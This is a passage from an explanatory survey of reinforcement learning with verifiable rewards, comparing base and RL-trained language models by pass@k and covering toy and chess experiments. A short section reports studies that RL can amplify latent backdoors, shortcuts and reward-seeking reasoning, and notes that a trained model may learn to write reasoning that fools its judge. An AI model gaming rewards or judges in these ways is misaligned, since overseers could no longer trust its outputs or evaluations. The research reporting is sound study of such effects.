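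Repeating problems also helped. With groups of 256, 1 of 10 runs took off with one pass through 400 problems, and all 10 did with eight passes. Repetition helped even when the total number of groups stayed the same. Based on the count, about 6 of 10 runs should have taken off. About 6 did when each problem was used once, but all 10 did when fewer problems were used 32 or 64 times each. This is probably because q grows as the model trains on a problem, while the prediction uses the base model's q throughout.

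The 90 failures resulted from a limited budget. For a switch as rare as 1 in 232, Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues repeated the training with four or eight times as many attempts, and 15 of 20 runs took off, close to the predicted 15.1. For a switch ten times rarer, they estimate that half of all runs would take off with about 40 times the original budget.

Splitting a fixed budget into several fresh starts made success less likely. A single long run took off for 9 of 10 base models, while at least one of eight short runs took off for only 3 of 10. A run that looks stuck may therefore have made progress that restarting would lose, which is consistent with the slow early growth in the two-outcome model.

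In one run, the model's probability of switching to the hammer on one of the nine rules rose by 93 percentage points, even though it never tried the hammer on that rule during training. No reward can have caused this directly. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues suggest that successes on the other rules taught the model a general habit of trying the other tool when the usual one fails. The result could support either side of the dispute, because training made common a general habit the base model already had, but also produced behaviour on this rule that never appeared in any of the run's attempts.

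If 35 successful groups were also the threshold for mathematics, a single problem with p = 1/10,000 would need about 350,000 attempts. A thousand such problems that all depended on the same habit would need only 350 attempts each. However, the figure of 35 is specific to this world and training recipe. The researchers tried twelve changes to the recipe, and a lower learning rate or a simpler optimizer required two to three times as many successful groups. The number of successful groups still predicted take-off better than the number of attempts or problems, but a fit to some recipes could not predict the threshold for recipes outside their range.

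The rules are also far more alike than real problems are, because they all follow one pattern. A habit learned on a chest works unchanged on an ice wall, whereas a trick from number theory may be useless in geometry. The largest model had 85 million parameters, and the whole language had 108 tokens. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues wanted to repeat the test on OLMo-3-7B, a model pretrained on ordinary text. They could not run the training, because even the final, fully trained version won only 60% of the normal games. Most of the losses came from invalid replies. Whether the same count works for large pretrained models is unknown.

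### Why the variety of answers can fall

All correct answers get the same reward, but ordinary training doesn't strengthen them equally. For a softmax over several outcomes, gradient ascent on expected reward moves the score of outcome i at the rate

dθᵢ/dt = πᵢ × (rᵢ − p)

where πᵢ is the outcome's probability and rᵢ its reward. For two correct outcomes a and b, the logarithm of their ratio therefore changes at the rate

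d ln(πₐ/π_b)/dt = (πₐ − π_b) × (1 − p)

As long as the model still makes mistakes, the gap between the more common solution and the rarer one keeps growing. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) describes this rich-get-richer effect in a control experiment where each prompt had its own policy.

Suppose a model uses method A 2% of the time and method B 1% of the time, both methods always work, and the other 97% of attempts fail in the same way. When training has raised the success rate to 50%, A is about six times as common as B, and at 99% it is about 50 times as common. The probability of B rises from 1% to 7%, then falls to about 2%. The best model under a KL penalty would keep the ratio at two to one throughout.

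If both methods start out equal, the exact gradient keeps them equal, but in practice the balance is unstable. A few lucky samples of A give it a small lead, which then grows.

Giving more weight to hard problems, as MaxRL does, doesn't remove this effect. On a single problem with exact gradients, the weight multiplies the changes in all scores equally, so the model passes through the same distributions at a different speed. This fits with Moussa and colleagues' finding that models trained with MaxRL lost most of the starting model's correct SQL strategies. Across many problems, the weighting could still help because problems the model already solves get less weight.

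Losing B does not lower pass@1 on this problem. It matters if other problems can be solved only with B, because the update changes parameters shared across problems and may make B less likely there too. Average accuracy can then rise while some problems become nearly impossible to solve by repeated sampling. This is one possible reason pass@k at large k sometimes falls after reinforcement learning.

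### Which traits become more common

The same reasoning applies to any feature of a model's outputs, such as a habit of checking results or a tendency to take shortcuts. In December 2026, the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, together with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, published Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring the training pressures that make such traits spread. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (Apollo Research, 2026) aims to identify the pressures that make misaligned traits more common, so that developers can address the cause. The framework is meant to replace mostly qualitative arguments with measurements, and the researchers tested it on several reinforcement learning pipelines.

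A simpler calculation shows what such a measurement can look like. Suppose an update multiplies the probability of each trajectory by 1 + ηA, where A is its advantage and the average advantage is zero. The share of trajectories with a given trait then changes by

η × Cov(A, trait)

where the covariance is positive if trajectories with the trait tend to earn more than average. This is a special case of the Price equation, which biologists use to describe natural selection. If a share f of trajectories has the trait, and they succeed more often than the rest by a difference d, then with the success rate as the baseline the covariance is f(1 − f)d. The same difference d therefore moves a trait that appears in half of all trajectories about 25 times as far as one that appears in 1%.

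Reinforcement learning can make a trait more common even when the trait doesn't cause success. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) tested this with GRPO on a small set of possible actions, where every quantity could be calculated exactly. The reward depended on a hidden quality of each action, and the researchers gave the actions a trait correlated with that quality. Traits became more common when the correlation was positive and rarer when it was negative, and the Price equation tracked the changes very closely. A verbal habit could spread simply because the model tends to use it in the kind of answer that succeeds.

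Such changes may also be predictable before training. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) measures, before reinforcement learning, how common a behaviour is and how far its rewards exceed those of the alternatives. Using both measurements gave better predictions than using the first alone. With a constant fitted to one training run, the equation also predicted whether a misbehaviour would become more or less common under different reward functions. But if a behaviour is rare, estimating how common it is takes many samples.

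A rare trait is more likely to become common during training if it is useful on many kinds of task. *Physics of RL*, a post describing a mathematical toy model, considers reasoning aimed at getting a high reward, which can help on any task, competing with behaviours that earn reward without such reasoning. The rarer this reasoning is in the starting model, the more diverse the tasks must be for it to dominate after training. On a graph with logarithmic axes, the boundary between the cases where it dominates and those where it doesn't is roughly a straight line. This is only a toy model, but the hammer runs worked similarly, in that successes on different rules all contributed to one general habit.

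Training can amplify harmful behaviour as well as useful behaviour. *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors* (Zhang, 2026) and *Shortcuts and Boundaries* (2026) both report that ordinary reinforcement learning can make unwanted behaviour common even when the model almost never showed it beforehand.

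## Comparing base models with their RL-trained versions

Researchers give a base model and its RL-trained version the same problems, draw many attempts from each, and check whether their pass@k curves cross. They do this to find out how often reinforcement learning makes some problems harder for the model while raising its average accuracy.

Suppose a test has ten problems. The base model solves each with probability 0.05. The trained model solves seven with probability 0.9 each and never solves the other three.

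| Attempts | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 63% |
| 2 | 10% | 69% |
| 16 | 56% | 70% |
| 24 | 71% | 70% |
| 256 | nearly 100% | 70% |

The trained model does far better with a single attempt, but the base model solves more of the test when both get 24 or more attempts.

A crossing like this shows that training lowered the success probability on some problems, because otherwise the trained model's curve could never fall below the base model's. The crossing doesn't show that those problems became impossible. If the trained model solved the three lost problems with probability 0.001 instead of zero, it would reach 77% with 256 attempts and nearly 100% with 10,000. A crossing also doesn't show that training added nothing, since a model that gains two problems and loses five also ends up with the lower curve. Separating gains from losses requires comparing the models problem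 by problem.

### Base models overtake at large k

Yue and colleagues compared models in mathematics, code and visual reasoning. For mathematics, they used Qwen2.5 base models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, and Llama-3.1-8B. The trained versions came from SimpleRL-Zoo, an open project that applied GRPO to these models on GSM8K and MATH problems and rewarded only correct answers. They added two trained models with high AIME scores, Oat-Zero-7B and DAPO-32B. For code and visual reasoning, they started from models that had already received further training before RLVR, because applying RLVR directly to a base model is often unstable in those domains.

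Yue and colleagues gave both models in each pair the same prompt, without worked examples, and in most tests allowed up to 16,384 tokens per answer. They drew 128 samples per problem on the larger mathematics sets and 1,024 per problem on AIME 2024 and another small competition set.

The trained models did better at small k, but the base models overtook them within tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, which has many physics problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 percentage points at k = 128. On AIME 2024, Oat-Zero-7B and DAPO-32B initially led by up to nearly 30 points but fell behind as k grew. The curves for code and visual reasoning looked similar.

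Lists of solved problems show which problems a model gained or lost in training, which averages can hide. On AIME 2024, Qwen2.5-7B solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once, and its trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others. On a subset of the programming contest problems in LiveCodeBench, the starting model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, losing four and gaining one. Part of such a difference is luck, since a model with a 1 in 1,000 chance of solving a problem on each attempt will fail all of 1,024 attempts about 36% of the time.

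Accuracies on Minerva fit this pattern. After RL training, there were more problems that Qwen2.5-7B solved nearly every time, fewer that it solved once in five or ten attempts, and more that it never solved.

Yue and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves on 2,000 problems from Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad-level mathematics, and kept 821 others for testing. Here are the results for GRPO as training continued:

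| Model | Omni-MATH test, k = 1 | Omni-MATH test, k = 256 | MATH-500, k = 1 | MATH-500, k = 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.2% | 69.1% | 34.5% | 96.2% |
| 150 steps | 25.1% | 68.3% | 74.4% | 97.2% |
| 300 steps | 27.1% | 66.6% | 75.4% | 96.0% |
| 450 steps | 28.3% | 63.9% | 76.3% | 95.4% |

These figures are less one-sided than the headline claim that base models overtake trained models on every benchmark. Yue and colleagues compared six algorithms, and at k = 256 three of the six trained models slightly beat the base model on the Omni-MATH test, while all six beat it on MATH-500. The margins are small, at most 0.6 points on Omni-MATH, or about five problems. The decline with longer training is clearer. By step 450, the GRPO model solved about 43 fewer test problems than the base model within 256 attempts. But each step used 128 problems, so 450 steps went through the 2,000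 training problems about 29 times. A model trained so often on the same narrow set may decline more than one trained on fresh problems.

Yue and colleagues also used these experiments to measure what they call the sampling efficiency gap, which is the base model's pass@256 minus the trained model's pass@1. For GRPO on the Omni-MATH test, the gap was 44 points (69.1 − 25.1), and it stayed above 40 for all six algorithms. So even if the base model's pass@256 were the limit of what training could achieve, these algorithms fell far short of it. That limit is an assumption, though, and lucky guesses inflate pass@256. The six algorithms also didn't include methods such as MaxRL, which puts more weight on rare successes.

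### Ruling out simpler explanations

A trained model usually has lower entropy than its base model, so its attempts are more alike, and this alone might explain why it scores lower at large k. Yue and colleagues tested this by raising the trained model's temperature until its average entropy per token matched the base model's. On one competition set, this meant raising the temperature from 0.6 to 0.9. The trained model's pass@k improved slightly but stayed below the base model's, so lower entropy explains only part of the gap.

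This control is weaker than it looks, because entropy per token doesn't measure how many different answers a model gives. A model's wording can vary at every step while its final answer stays the same. Wu and colleagues found that RLVR sometimes raised entropy per token while reducing the number of distinct final answers.

Drawing 32 attempts per problem during training instead of 8 raised pass@128 somewhat, although the base model still eventually outperformed the trained one. Adding a small KL penalty left pass@1 about the same but lowered pass@128 considerably. One might have expected pass@128 to rise, since the penalty is meant to keep the model close to its starting point.

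Yue and colleagues claim that all the trained model's reasoning paths already existed in the base model, based partly on the perplexity comparison discussed earlier. That comparison covered only two AIME problems, with 16 answers to each from both models. This sample is far too small to support a claim about all reasoning paths, even if perplexity were a reliable test.

Distillation gave a different result. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which was trained on DeepSeek-R1's written solutions, solved clearly more problems than its base model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, at every k. Oat-Zero-7B, trained from the same base model by reinforcement learning, did not. Yue and colleagues take this as evidence that distillation adds new reasoning patterns and RLVR doesn't. The result does show that a 7-billion-parameter model can learn to solve many more problems. However, the teacher is a much larger model that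 learned to reason partly through reinforcement learning, so the result doesn't rule out that reinforcement learning can produce such patterns.

Yue and colleagues suggest that RLVR stays within the base model's range because the space of possible texts is so large. Most outputs that differ from what the base model usually produces are nonsense and receive no reward, so training reinforces the usual outputs. They leave open whether much more training, or agents that interact with an environment over many turns, would go beyond the base model's range.

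### Are the late successes guesses?

A program that guessed AIME answers at random would solve about 64% of the problems if it had 1,024 attempts at each. If the base model's successes at large k are mostly guesses, a crossing between its curve and the RL-trained model's curve there is weak evidence about reasoning.

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* makes this objection and proposes a stricter measure, CoT-Pass@K. An attempt counts as correct only if both the answer and the chain of thought (CoT), the reasoning written before the answer, are right. The calculation is otherwise the same as for pass@k.

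The researchers applied CoT-Pass@K to Qwen2.5-32B and its RL-trained version, DAPO-Qwen-32B. On AIME 2024 and AIME 2025, the base model caught up under ordinary pass@k, as Yue and colleagues had found, but the trained model stayed clearly ahead under CoT-Pass@K at every K up to 1,024. The gap was largest on AIME 2025, which came out after the base model's training data ended. It was smaller on easier competition problems, because the base model could also solve those with sound reasoning given enough attempts. RLVR did not improve results on Minerva, perhaps because DAPO's training problems were all mathematics with whole-number answers.

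The stricter measure removes solutions that reach the correct answer through faulty reasoning. In a problem about rhombuses whose corners lie on a hyperbola, the base model wrongly claimed that a rhombus with perpendicular diagonals must be a square, and it contradicted the problem by placing the diagonals' crossing point away from the origin. It still arrived at the correct answer, 480. In another solution, it set up a volume calculation with wrong entries, never carried it out, and then stated the correct answer, 104. It may have guessed 104, or memorised it, since AIME 2024 may have been in the training data.

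Yue and colleagues had anticipated the objection about guessing. They first asked Qwen2.5-7B to answer the 30 AIME 2024 problems without reasoning and removed the 12 that it occasionally got right. The curves for the other 18 showed a similar trend. Their hand check of the hardest solved problems also covered the trained model, which had at least one sound solution to four of six AIME problems and 23 of 25 GSM8K problems. That was about the same as the base model's five of six and 24 of 25, so in this small sample guessing was no more common in the base model.

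### Can the judge be trusted?

CoT-Pass@K requires judging many thousands of solutions, so its developers used another language model, DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, as the judge. According to an earlier version of *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, the judge receives the problem and the solution, looks for missing steps and for errors in calculation, logic or concepts, and ends with a yes or no. It checks each solution three times. The solution passes under a lenient rule if at least one check accepts it, under a strict rule if all three do, and under a third rule if a majority do.

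Even small error rates in the judge matter a great deal, because a problem counts as solved if the judge accepts just one of 1,024 solutions. Suppose the judge accepts flawed reasoning 10% of the time, independently at each check, and the base model reaches the right answer by flawed reasoning in 20 of its attempts. The chance of wrongly crediting the model with a sound solution would be nearly 100% under the lenient rule and only 2% under the strict one.

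The strict rule can instead reject sound solutions. If the judge rejects sound reasoning 20% of the time and its errors are independent, a sound solution passes all three checks only about half the time. The rule would then often reject a base model's only sound solution, but it would hardly affect the result for a trained model with hundreds of them. The real errors are probably less independent, because the same judge reading the same text tends to make the same mistake.

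The researchers read some of the difficult cases themselves, mainly problems where the base model had a few correct answers and the judge rejected all of them, and they agreed with the judge's objections. This is a good way to find wrong rejections, but it does little to detect flawed solutions by the trained model that the judge accepted. The researchers acknowledge that the trained model may have learned to write reasoning in which this judge finds no errors. It would be more convincing if mathematicians checked accepted solutions from both models without knowing which model wrote them.

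Guessing plays little part in tests on code, but the evidence there conflicts. Both of the RL-trained code models that Yue and colleagues tested lost their lead at large k. But AceReason-Nemotron-7B solved more problems than its starting model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, on most versions of LiveCodeBench with up to 1,024 attempts. Skywork-OR1, also RL-trained, kept a lead over the same starting model, and at large k that lead came entirely from medium and hard problems. RL-trained models therefore often lose their lead on code at large k, but not always.

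### Why rewarding answers can improve reasoning

The verifier in RLVR checks only the final answer, but training can still improve the reasoning. Suppose that sound reasoning leads to the right answer 90% of the time and flawed reasoning 10% of the time, and that one attempt in ten is sound. Then 18% of attempts are right. In a large group, GRPO gives sound attempts an average advantage of about 1.87 and flawed ones about −0.21, so sound reasoning becomes more common. The argument only requires that sound reasoning succeeds more often than flawed reasoning. It also holds if the base model already reasoned soundly in one attempt out of ten, so it doesn't show whether the sound solutions were new.

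The pressure toward sound reasoning also fades before the flawed reasoning is gone. The CoT-Pass@K paper repeated DAPO's training and looked at the training problems that the model had learned to answer correctly almost every time. For the median problem, the judge accepted the reasoning behind only about 70% of the correct answers. Under GRPO, the model learns nothing more from such problems, so the flawed reasoning stays.

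In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model uses the reasoning it writes. They cut the reasoning off after each token, measured how likely the model was to give its final answer at that point, and compared this with the probability after the full reasoning. If the probability is already the same at the start, the reasoning has no influence on the answer. They also deleted the answer from the reasoning and gave the rest to another model, once with the question and once without it. If that model reaches the same answer both times, the reasoning is clear enough on its own.

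One study trained an instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-3B with RLVR on 40 tasks from Reasoning Gym, a collection of puzzles with automatic checks. The influence of the reasoning on the answer fell in 19 tasks, and the clarity of the reasoning fell in 17. On matrix manipulation, for example, accuracy could improve while the reasoning shrank to a vague plan. On tasks where both measures ended low, a model trained to answer directly did about as well. Both measures rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 points.

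This limits what a judge of written reasoning can show, because sound text doesn't prove that the model used that reasoning to reach its answer. It also counts against assuming that RLVR improves reasoning wherever it improves accuracy. It doesn't refute the AIME results, since a small model can do many of these puzzles without written steps, which is much less plausible for a hard competition problem. Both measures rose when a small amount of training on good worked solutions preceded RLVR, and also when the measures were added to the reward.

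### Longer training

Liu and colleagues raised another objection to the results of Yue and colleagues in *ProRL* (2025), arguing that earlier studies often trained in a single field, such as mathematics, and stopped before the model could explore. ProRL trains for much longer on a wide range of tasks. It includes a KL penalty and periodically replaces the reference model in that penalty, so that the model can keep moving away from where it started. Liu and colleagues reported new reasoning patterns after this training, but also some loss in pass@k.

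Wu and colleagues compared two versions of the 1.5-billion-parameter ProRL model with their starting model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B. They also compared several pairs of larger models. For each problem, they recorded whether each model gave a correct answer within 4,096 or 8,192 attempts in mathematics, up to 16,384 in Reasoning Gym, and up to 2,048 elsewhere.

| Trained model | Solved by both | Gained | Lost |
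|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL-1.5B, version 1 | 2,400 | 36 | 163 |
| ProRL-1.5B, version 2 | 2,388 | 48 | 175 |
| AceReason-Nemotron-7B | 2,715 | 28 | 56 |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | 2,685 | 26 | 86 |
| AceReason-Nemotron-14B | 2,418 | 8 | 23 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus, 14B | 2,474 | 16 | 23 |
| OLMo-2-1B, mathematics only | 761 | 83 | 104 |

Every model lost more problems than it gained, but most problems stayed solvable. All the models except OLMo kept 93% to 99% of the problems their starting models could solve.

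Some of the gains and losses are due to chance. If a problem has a success probability of 1 in 4,096 under both models, each solves it at least once in 4,096 attempts about 63% of the time, so it appears as a gain 23% of the time and as a loss equally often. Chance alone would produce about as many gains as losses. Chance could explain the figures for Phi-4-reasoning-plus and OLMo, but not 175 losses against 48 gains.

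The second ProRL model gained 9 problems and lost 62 in mathematics, and gained 39 and lost 113 in other subjects. In Reasoning Gym, ProRL made new problems solvable in tasks such as Boxnet, dice puzzles and one-dimensional pattern puzzles. On graph colouring and making palindromes, the base and trained models both eventually solved nearly everything, but the trained model needed fewer attempts. On counting legs, working out family relationships and power functions, the trained model lost problems. An average over all these tasks would hide the gains in some and the losses in others.

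Wu and colleagues checked only the answers to the mathematics problems, so the losses there are open to the guessing objection. On AIME 2024, the starting model solved 28 of the 30 problems (93.3%) within 8,192 attempts, and ProRL solved 25 (83.3%). A random guesser would be expected to solve practically all 30 in that many attempts. A trained model that settles on fewer answers makes fewer different guesses, so some of the problems it lost may be ones that its starting model had solved only by guessing.

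Results for AceReason-Nemotron-7B support both sides of the dispute. It solved more problems than its starting model on most versions of LiveCodeBench, but on the wider set of tasks used by Wu and colleagues, it lost twice as many problems as it gained. Developers and critics can therefore correctly report opposite effects on the range of problems a model can solve if they use different tests.

None of these starting models, except perhaps OLMo's, was a pure base model. The ProRL and AceReason comparisons, for example, show the effect of reinforcement learning after distillation. Distillation may already have added many of the solutions that the models could otherwise have discovered during reinforcement learning.

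### Tests from 2026

Newer comparisons have not resolved the disagreement. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, compared Qwen3-14B before and after 200 steps of RLVR on 30 mathematics problems. Training raised pass@1 by 2.1 points and pass@4 through pass@16 by about 4.8 points. At k = 64, the starting model solved 20 problems and the trained model solved 19, and the trained model solved none of the ten problems that the starting model failed. Verma concluded that RLVR sharpens a model without expanding its abilities, and cancelled a longer run because of this result.

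A difference of one problem can easily be luck. Verma partly concedes this by calling the test decisive only for his own set-up. He also didn't try ProRL's recipe. The starting model already had a thinking mode, so it had probably received further training after pretraining. The trained model may be a poor example too. According to another chapter, full fine-tuning of the 14-billion-parameter model for 200 steps cut its AIME score from 45.8% to 22.2%, while training with LoRA left the score about the same. The crossing could reflect general damage from full fine-tuning more than anything inherent in RLVR.

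Experiments by Zhang and colleagues on AIME and by Moussa and colleagues on database queries, also from 2026, found that base models with about 4 billion parameters scored almost the same as their trained versions at large k. Neither result suggests that training greatly changed what the models could eventually solve.

Results on agents, which act over many steps and use tools, look better for reinforcement learning. On the tasks in *KARL* (2026), two attempts by the RL-trained agent beat sixteen by its base model. This is a large practical gain, since an agent's attempts can be long and expensive. But the comparison stops at k = 16, where the base model may still be improving. In the ten-problem example above, two attempts by the trained model also beat sixteen by the base model, 69% to 56%, but the base model overtakes it at k = 24. Sixteen failures on a task are too few to show that the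 trained agent learned something its base model couldn't do.

We might expect agents to differ from mathematics models, because an agent gets information from its environment and its success may depend on a long series of actions. A modest improvement at each action could then make rare successes common, as in the example with 41 choices. Whether this counts as new behaviour depends on how often the base model succeeded, and measuring that would take many more attempts.

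### What a fair comparison needs

The base model should get enough attempts at each problem to reveal rare solutions. A reasonable minimum is the number of attempts made at each problem during training. By step 450, Yue and colleagues' GRPO run had made about 230 attempts at each training problem on average, close to the 256 they used for testing. If the base model can solve a problem within the number of attempts made during training, repeated sampling would have found a solution with similar compute. Showing that training found something beyond the base model's reach requires testing the base model with far more attempts.

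RLVR often makes answers longer, and one long answer can contain several tries at the problem. If the trained model writes four times as much per attempt, 64 of its attempts use about as many tokens as 256 from the base model. Researchers should therefore report results by total tokens as well as by the number of attempts, k.

A fair test would compare the models with each at its best temperature for each value of k, since a single temperature rarely suits both small and large k. Those temperatures should be chosen on a separate set of problems. Yue and colleagues used 0.6 for both models because the base model got worse above 1, while the trained model hardly changed.

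The prompt can affect a model's score as much as the training does. In Yue and colleagues' experiments, Qwen2.5-7B scored 34.5% on MATH-500 with one attempt, and GRPO raised this to 74.4%. Karan and Du got 62.8% from the same base model with their own prompt and a lower temperature. Much of the apparent gain may therefore come from learning to follow the prompt and present an answer properly. Yue and colleagues left out worked examples so that the comparison would not depend on them. This is reasonable, but it handicaps the base model, most of all at small k. Testing both models with several prompts would show how much of the difference comes from the wording.

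The problems should be newer than both models' training data, and their answers should be hard to guess. There should also be enough problems, because on AIME, which has 30, each one is worth 3.3 percentage points. A useful control is to sample the base model twice and count the problems it gains and loses between the two runs. If a problem has a success probability of 1 in 1,000, exactly one of two sets of 1,000 attempts from the same model will contain a correct solution 46% of the time. Only gains and losses beyond those in the control can be effects of training.

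Finally, someone has to check how the model got its answers. Unit tests and formal proofs automate most of this checking. For ordinary mathematics, people should read a random sample of accepted and rejected solutions without knowing which model wrote them. They should look most closely at problems that one model solved only once or twice, because a few wrong verdicts there can determine which model's curve is higher.

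## Experiments in which the starting abilities are known

Nobody knows exactly what a model trained on web text could already do before reinforcement learning. The training data contain trillions of tokens, developers seldom publish them, and a method that never appears in thousands of the model's samples may still have been in the data many times. This uncertainty made the gains from random rewards hard to interpret.

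Even two base models may differ in ways that nobody outside the developer can check. Many developers add a stage called mid-training, in which the model keeps predicting the next token, but on selected data such as worked solutions. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (Zhang, Neubig and Yue, 2025) cites evidence that this stage explains much of why Qwen models respond better to reinforcement learning than Llama models do. After mid-training on structured reasoning, Llama models reached results comparable to Qwen's.

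Four studies try to remove this uncertainty. Two train small models from scratch on data the researchers chose. The other two use invented tasks but start from an existing language model, so the researchers have less control over what the model already knew.

### Chess

Shen and colleagues trained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters on online chess games played in 2022. Each move takes four tokens from a vocabulary of 81, so the models learned nothing but chess. The researchers removed every game that passed through a position used in the later puzzles, which means no model could have memorised an answer.

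They then fine-tuned the models on 33,000 puzzles. Each example listed several possible continuations of the game, sampled from a pretrained model, followed by the one that a verifier, such as the chess engine Stockfish, rated best. The models learned to write out candidate lines before choosing a move. In the last stage, they trained the models with GRPO on 62,300 puzzles, with a reward of 1 for finding every move of the solution and 0 otherwise.

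From 36 combinations of pretraining and reinforcement learning, Shen and colleagues derived a joint scaling law:

R = f(L) + g(N, T) × (log₁₀ C − log₁₀ C₀)

R is the share of medium-difficulty puzzles that a model solves in one attempt, and L is its pretraining loss on unseen games. N is the number of parameters, T the number of pretraining tokens, and C the compute spent on reinforcement learning. When C equals the reference amount C₀ (10²⁰ operations), the second term is zero and R is f(L), or roughly 0.03 + 130 × e^(−12.9L). A model with a loss of 0.55 should then solve 14% of the puzzles, and one with a loss of 0.50 should solve 24%.

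The other function, g, is the gain from each tenfold increase in C. It rises by about 1.7 percentage points when a model has had ten times as much pretraining data, and by less when the model is ten times larger. The typical error was about 2 points for a run left out of the fit, and about 5 points when Shen and colleagues left out every run of the largest model size. They saw the same pattern in mathematics, using 14 saved copies of a 1-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model.

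Both sides of the dispute can accept this law, since a better pretrained model could gain more either because it has more good moves to amplify or because it has more to build on. The law covers only pass@1. In the larger models, pass@16 stayed almost flat or fell slightly during reinforcement learning, and more pretraining often raised it more than the same compute spent on reinforcement learning.

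A more direct test compares the probabilities of individual moves before and after training. If training only sharpened the fine-tuned model, the new move probabilities should equal the old ones raised to a single power α and rescaled. Power sampling applies the same operation to the probabilities of whole texts.

Shen and colleagues fitted the exponent α for one model with 50 million parameters, averaging each move's probability over 128 sampled lines of reasoning. The best-fitting single exponent rose from 1.05 after 50 training steps to 1.35 after 750, so the model became sharper on average. But applying that exponent removed only 17% of the distance between the old and new probabilities. When they fitted each position separately, the middle half of the exponents ranged from 1.14 to 2.81.

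This rules out only a simple form of sharpening. As in the earlier example with tokens A and B, sharpening whole lines of reasoning could change the probabilities of individual moves in a way that no single exponent fits. Reweighting also remains possible, because a reward for correct answers makes good moves more likely whatever their earlier rank.

Shen and colleagues next sorted the changes by what happened to the correct move:

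| Change | Correct move before RL | After RL | Where it is common |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ground-truth amplification | among the three likeliest | still there, with a higher probability | easy puzzles |
| Tail discovery | outside the top three, with probability below 0.05 | among the top three | hard puzzles |
| Wrong-mode amplification | outside the top three | still outside, while the favourite wrong move gains | hard puzzles |

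On hard puzzles, the same training raises the probability of some correct moves that the model had almost never chosen, but it also reinforces mistakes in other positions. This helps explain why pass@1 rose while pass@16 hardly changed.

A probability of 0.05 is not very low, so the term "tail discovery" can overstate how new a move is. A move with probability 0.04 turns up at least once in 28% of groups of eight attempts, and is 400 times as likely as a solution that appears once in 10,000 attempts. A puzzle that needs three such moves would be solved about once in 16,000 attempts, but the categories describe one position at a time, so we can't tell how rare the complete solutions were.

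The comparison also starts from the fine-tuned model, and an engine may have helped choose the examples used for fine-tuning. On one very hard puzzle, the pretrained model gave about 95% of its probability to a wrong move. Fine-tuning spread that probability over many moves, and reinforcement learning then made the correct move the most likely. Fine-tuning therefore produced part of the change from the pretrained model.

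The written reasoning changed less than the choice of moves. In the 50-million-parameter model, the entropy of the chosen move fell by almost half, while the entropy per token of the reasoning fell by 8%. The models listed more and better candidate moves, but looked only slightly further ahead and still struggled to recover continuations of more than five moves.

### Combining functions that the model already knows

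A chess model has seen millions of games, so it is hard to say which skills a good move combines. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, instead defined each skill as a function that transforms a string. Suppose f reverses a string and g repeats its last letter. Then f turns "abc" into "cba", and g(f(abc)) is "cbaa". A problem's depth is the number of functions nested in it.

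Yuan and colleagues first taught an existing language model the individual functions by next-token prediction. The later problems didn't define the functions, so the model had to remember what each one did. In the reinforcement learning stage, some models were trained on single functions and others on combinations. The data sets released with *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* contain 500,000 training problems at depth one, another 500,000 at depth two, and a separate test set that goes to depth eight.

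Reinforcement learning on single functions made the model good at those functions, but it still failed to combine them. After training on combinations of two, it could solve new pairs and also deeper combinations than any in its training. The skill also carried over to a different task, as long as the model could already perform that task's basic operations. Next-token training on the same data produced none of these results. Yuan and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning can teach new skills by composing old ones. They also argue that the gap in pass@k between base and trained models closes only on problems where the base model already does fairly well, and widens on hard ones.

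The model must have changed in some way specific to combining functions. Practice on single functions should also have made each step more reliable, but it didn't help with combinations. Without that comparison, the improvement could have come from reliability alone. A model that applies each function correctly half the time solves 25% of problems at depth two and 0.4% at depth eight. At 90% per function, it solves 81% and 43%, without any new skill.

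The model may already have been able to compose functions. Nested functions are common in code and mathematics, so an existing language model has almost certainly seen them. Reinforcement learning could have taken a familiar method, writing down one result and applying the next function to it, and made the model use it often on these unfamiliar functions.

*Select and Improve* (2026) reports a result that fits this reading. Its problems are chains of calculations in a finite field (a number system with finitely many elements), and reinforcement learning used chains of three to five parts. Accuracy improved substantially when the earlier fine-tuning data included two-part chains. Otherwise it didn't improve, even though the model had every individual skill. The paper acknowledges that this is in tension with Yuan and colleagues' result. The results may differ because of what the starting models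 had seen, or because of chain length, since a first success is less likely on a three-part problem than on a two-part one.

Next-token prediction can teach composition when the training data show each intermediate result. *Compositional Capabilities of Autoregressive Transformers* (2023) trained small transformers by next-token prediction on step-by-step examples of 30 to 100 combinations of five functions. The models then solved 3,125 combinations almost perfectly, while a model that had seen only single functions did not. The failure in Yuan and colleagues' experiment therefore doesn't extend to every kind of fine-tuning.

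Two later papers reused the string task. *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026) used fine-tuning examples that already contained combinations, and found that reinforcement learning then raised accuracy substantially across depths. *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) removed functions that duplicated others or left most inputs unchanged, and kept only problems in which every function affected the final answer. Without such checks, a problem with five functions may require only three or four steps. The starting model had practised all 441 ordered pairs of the 21 functions, so the paper doesn't test whether composition can be learned from single functions.

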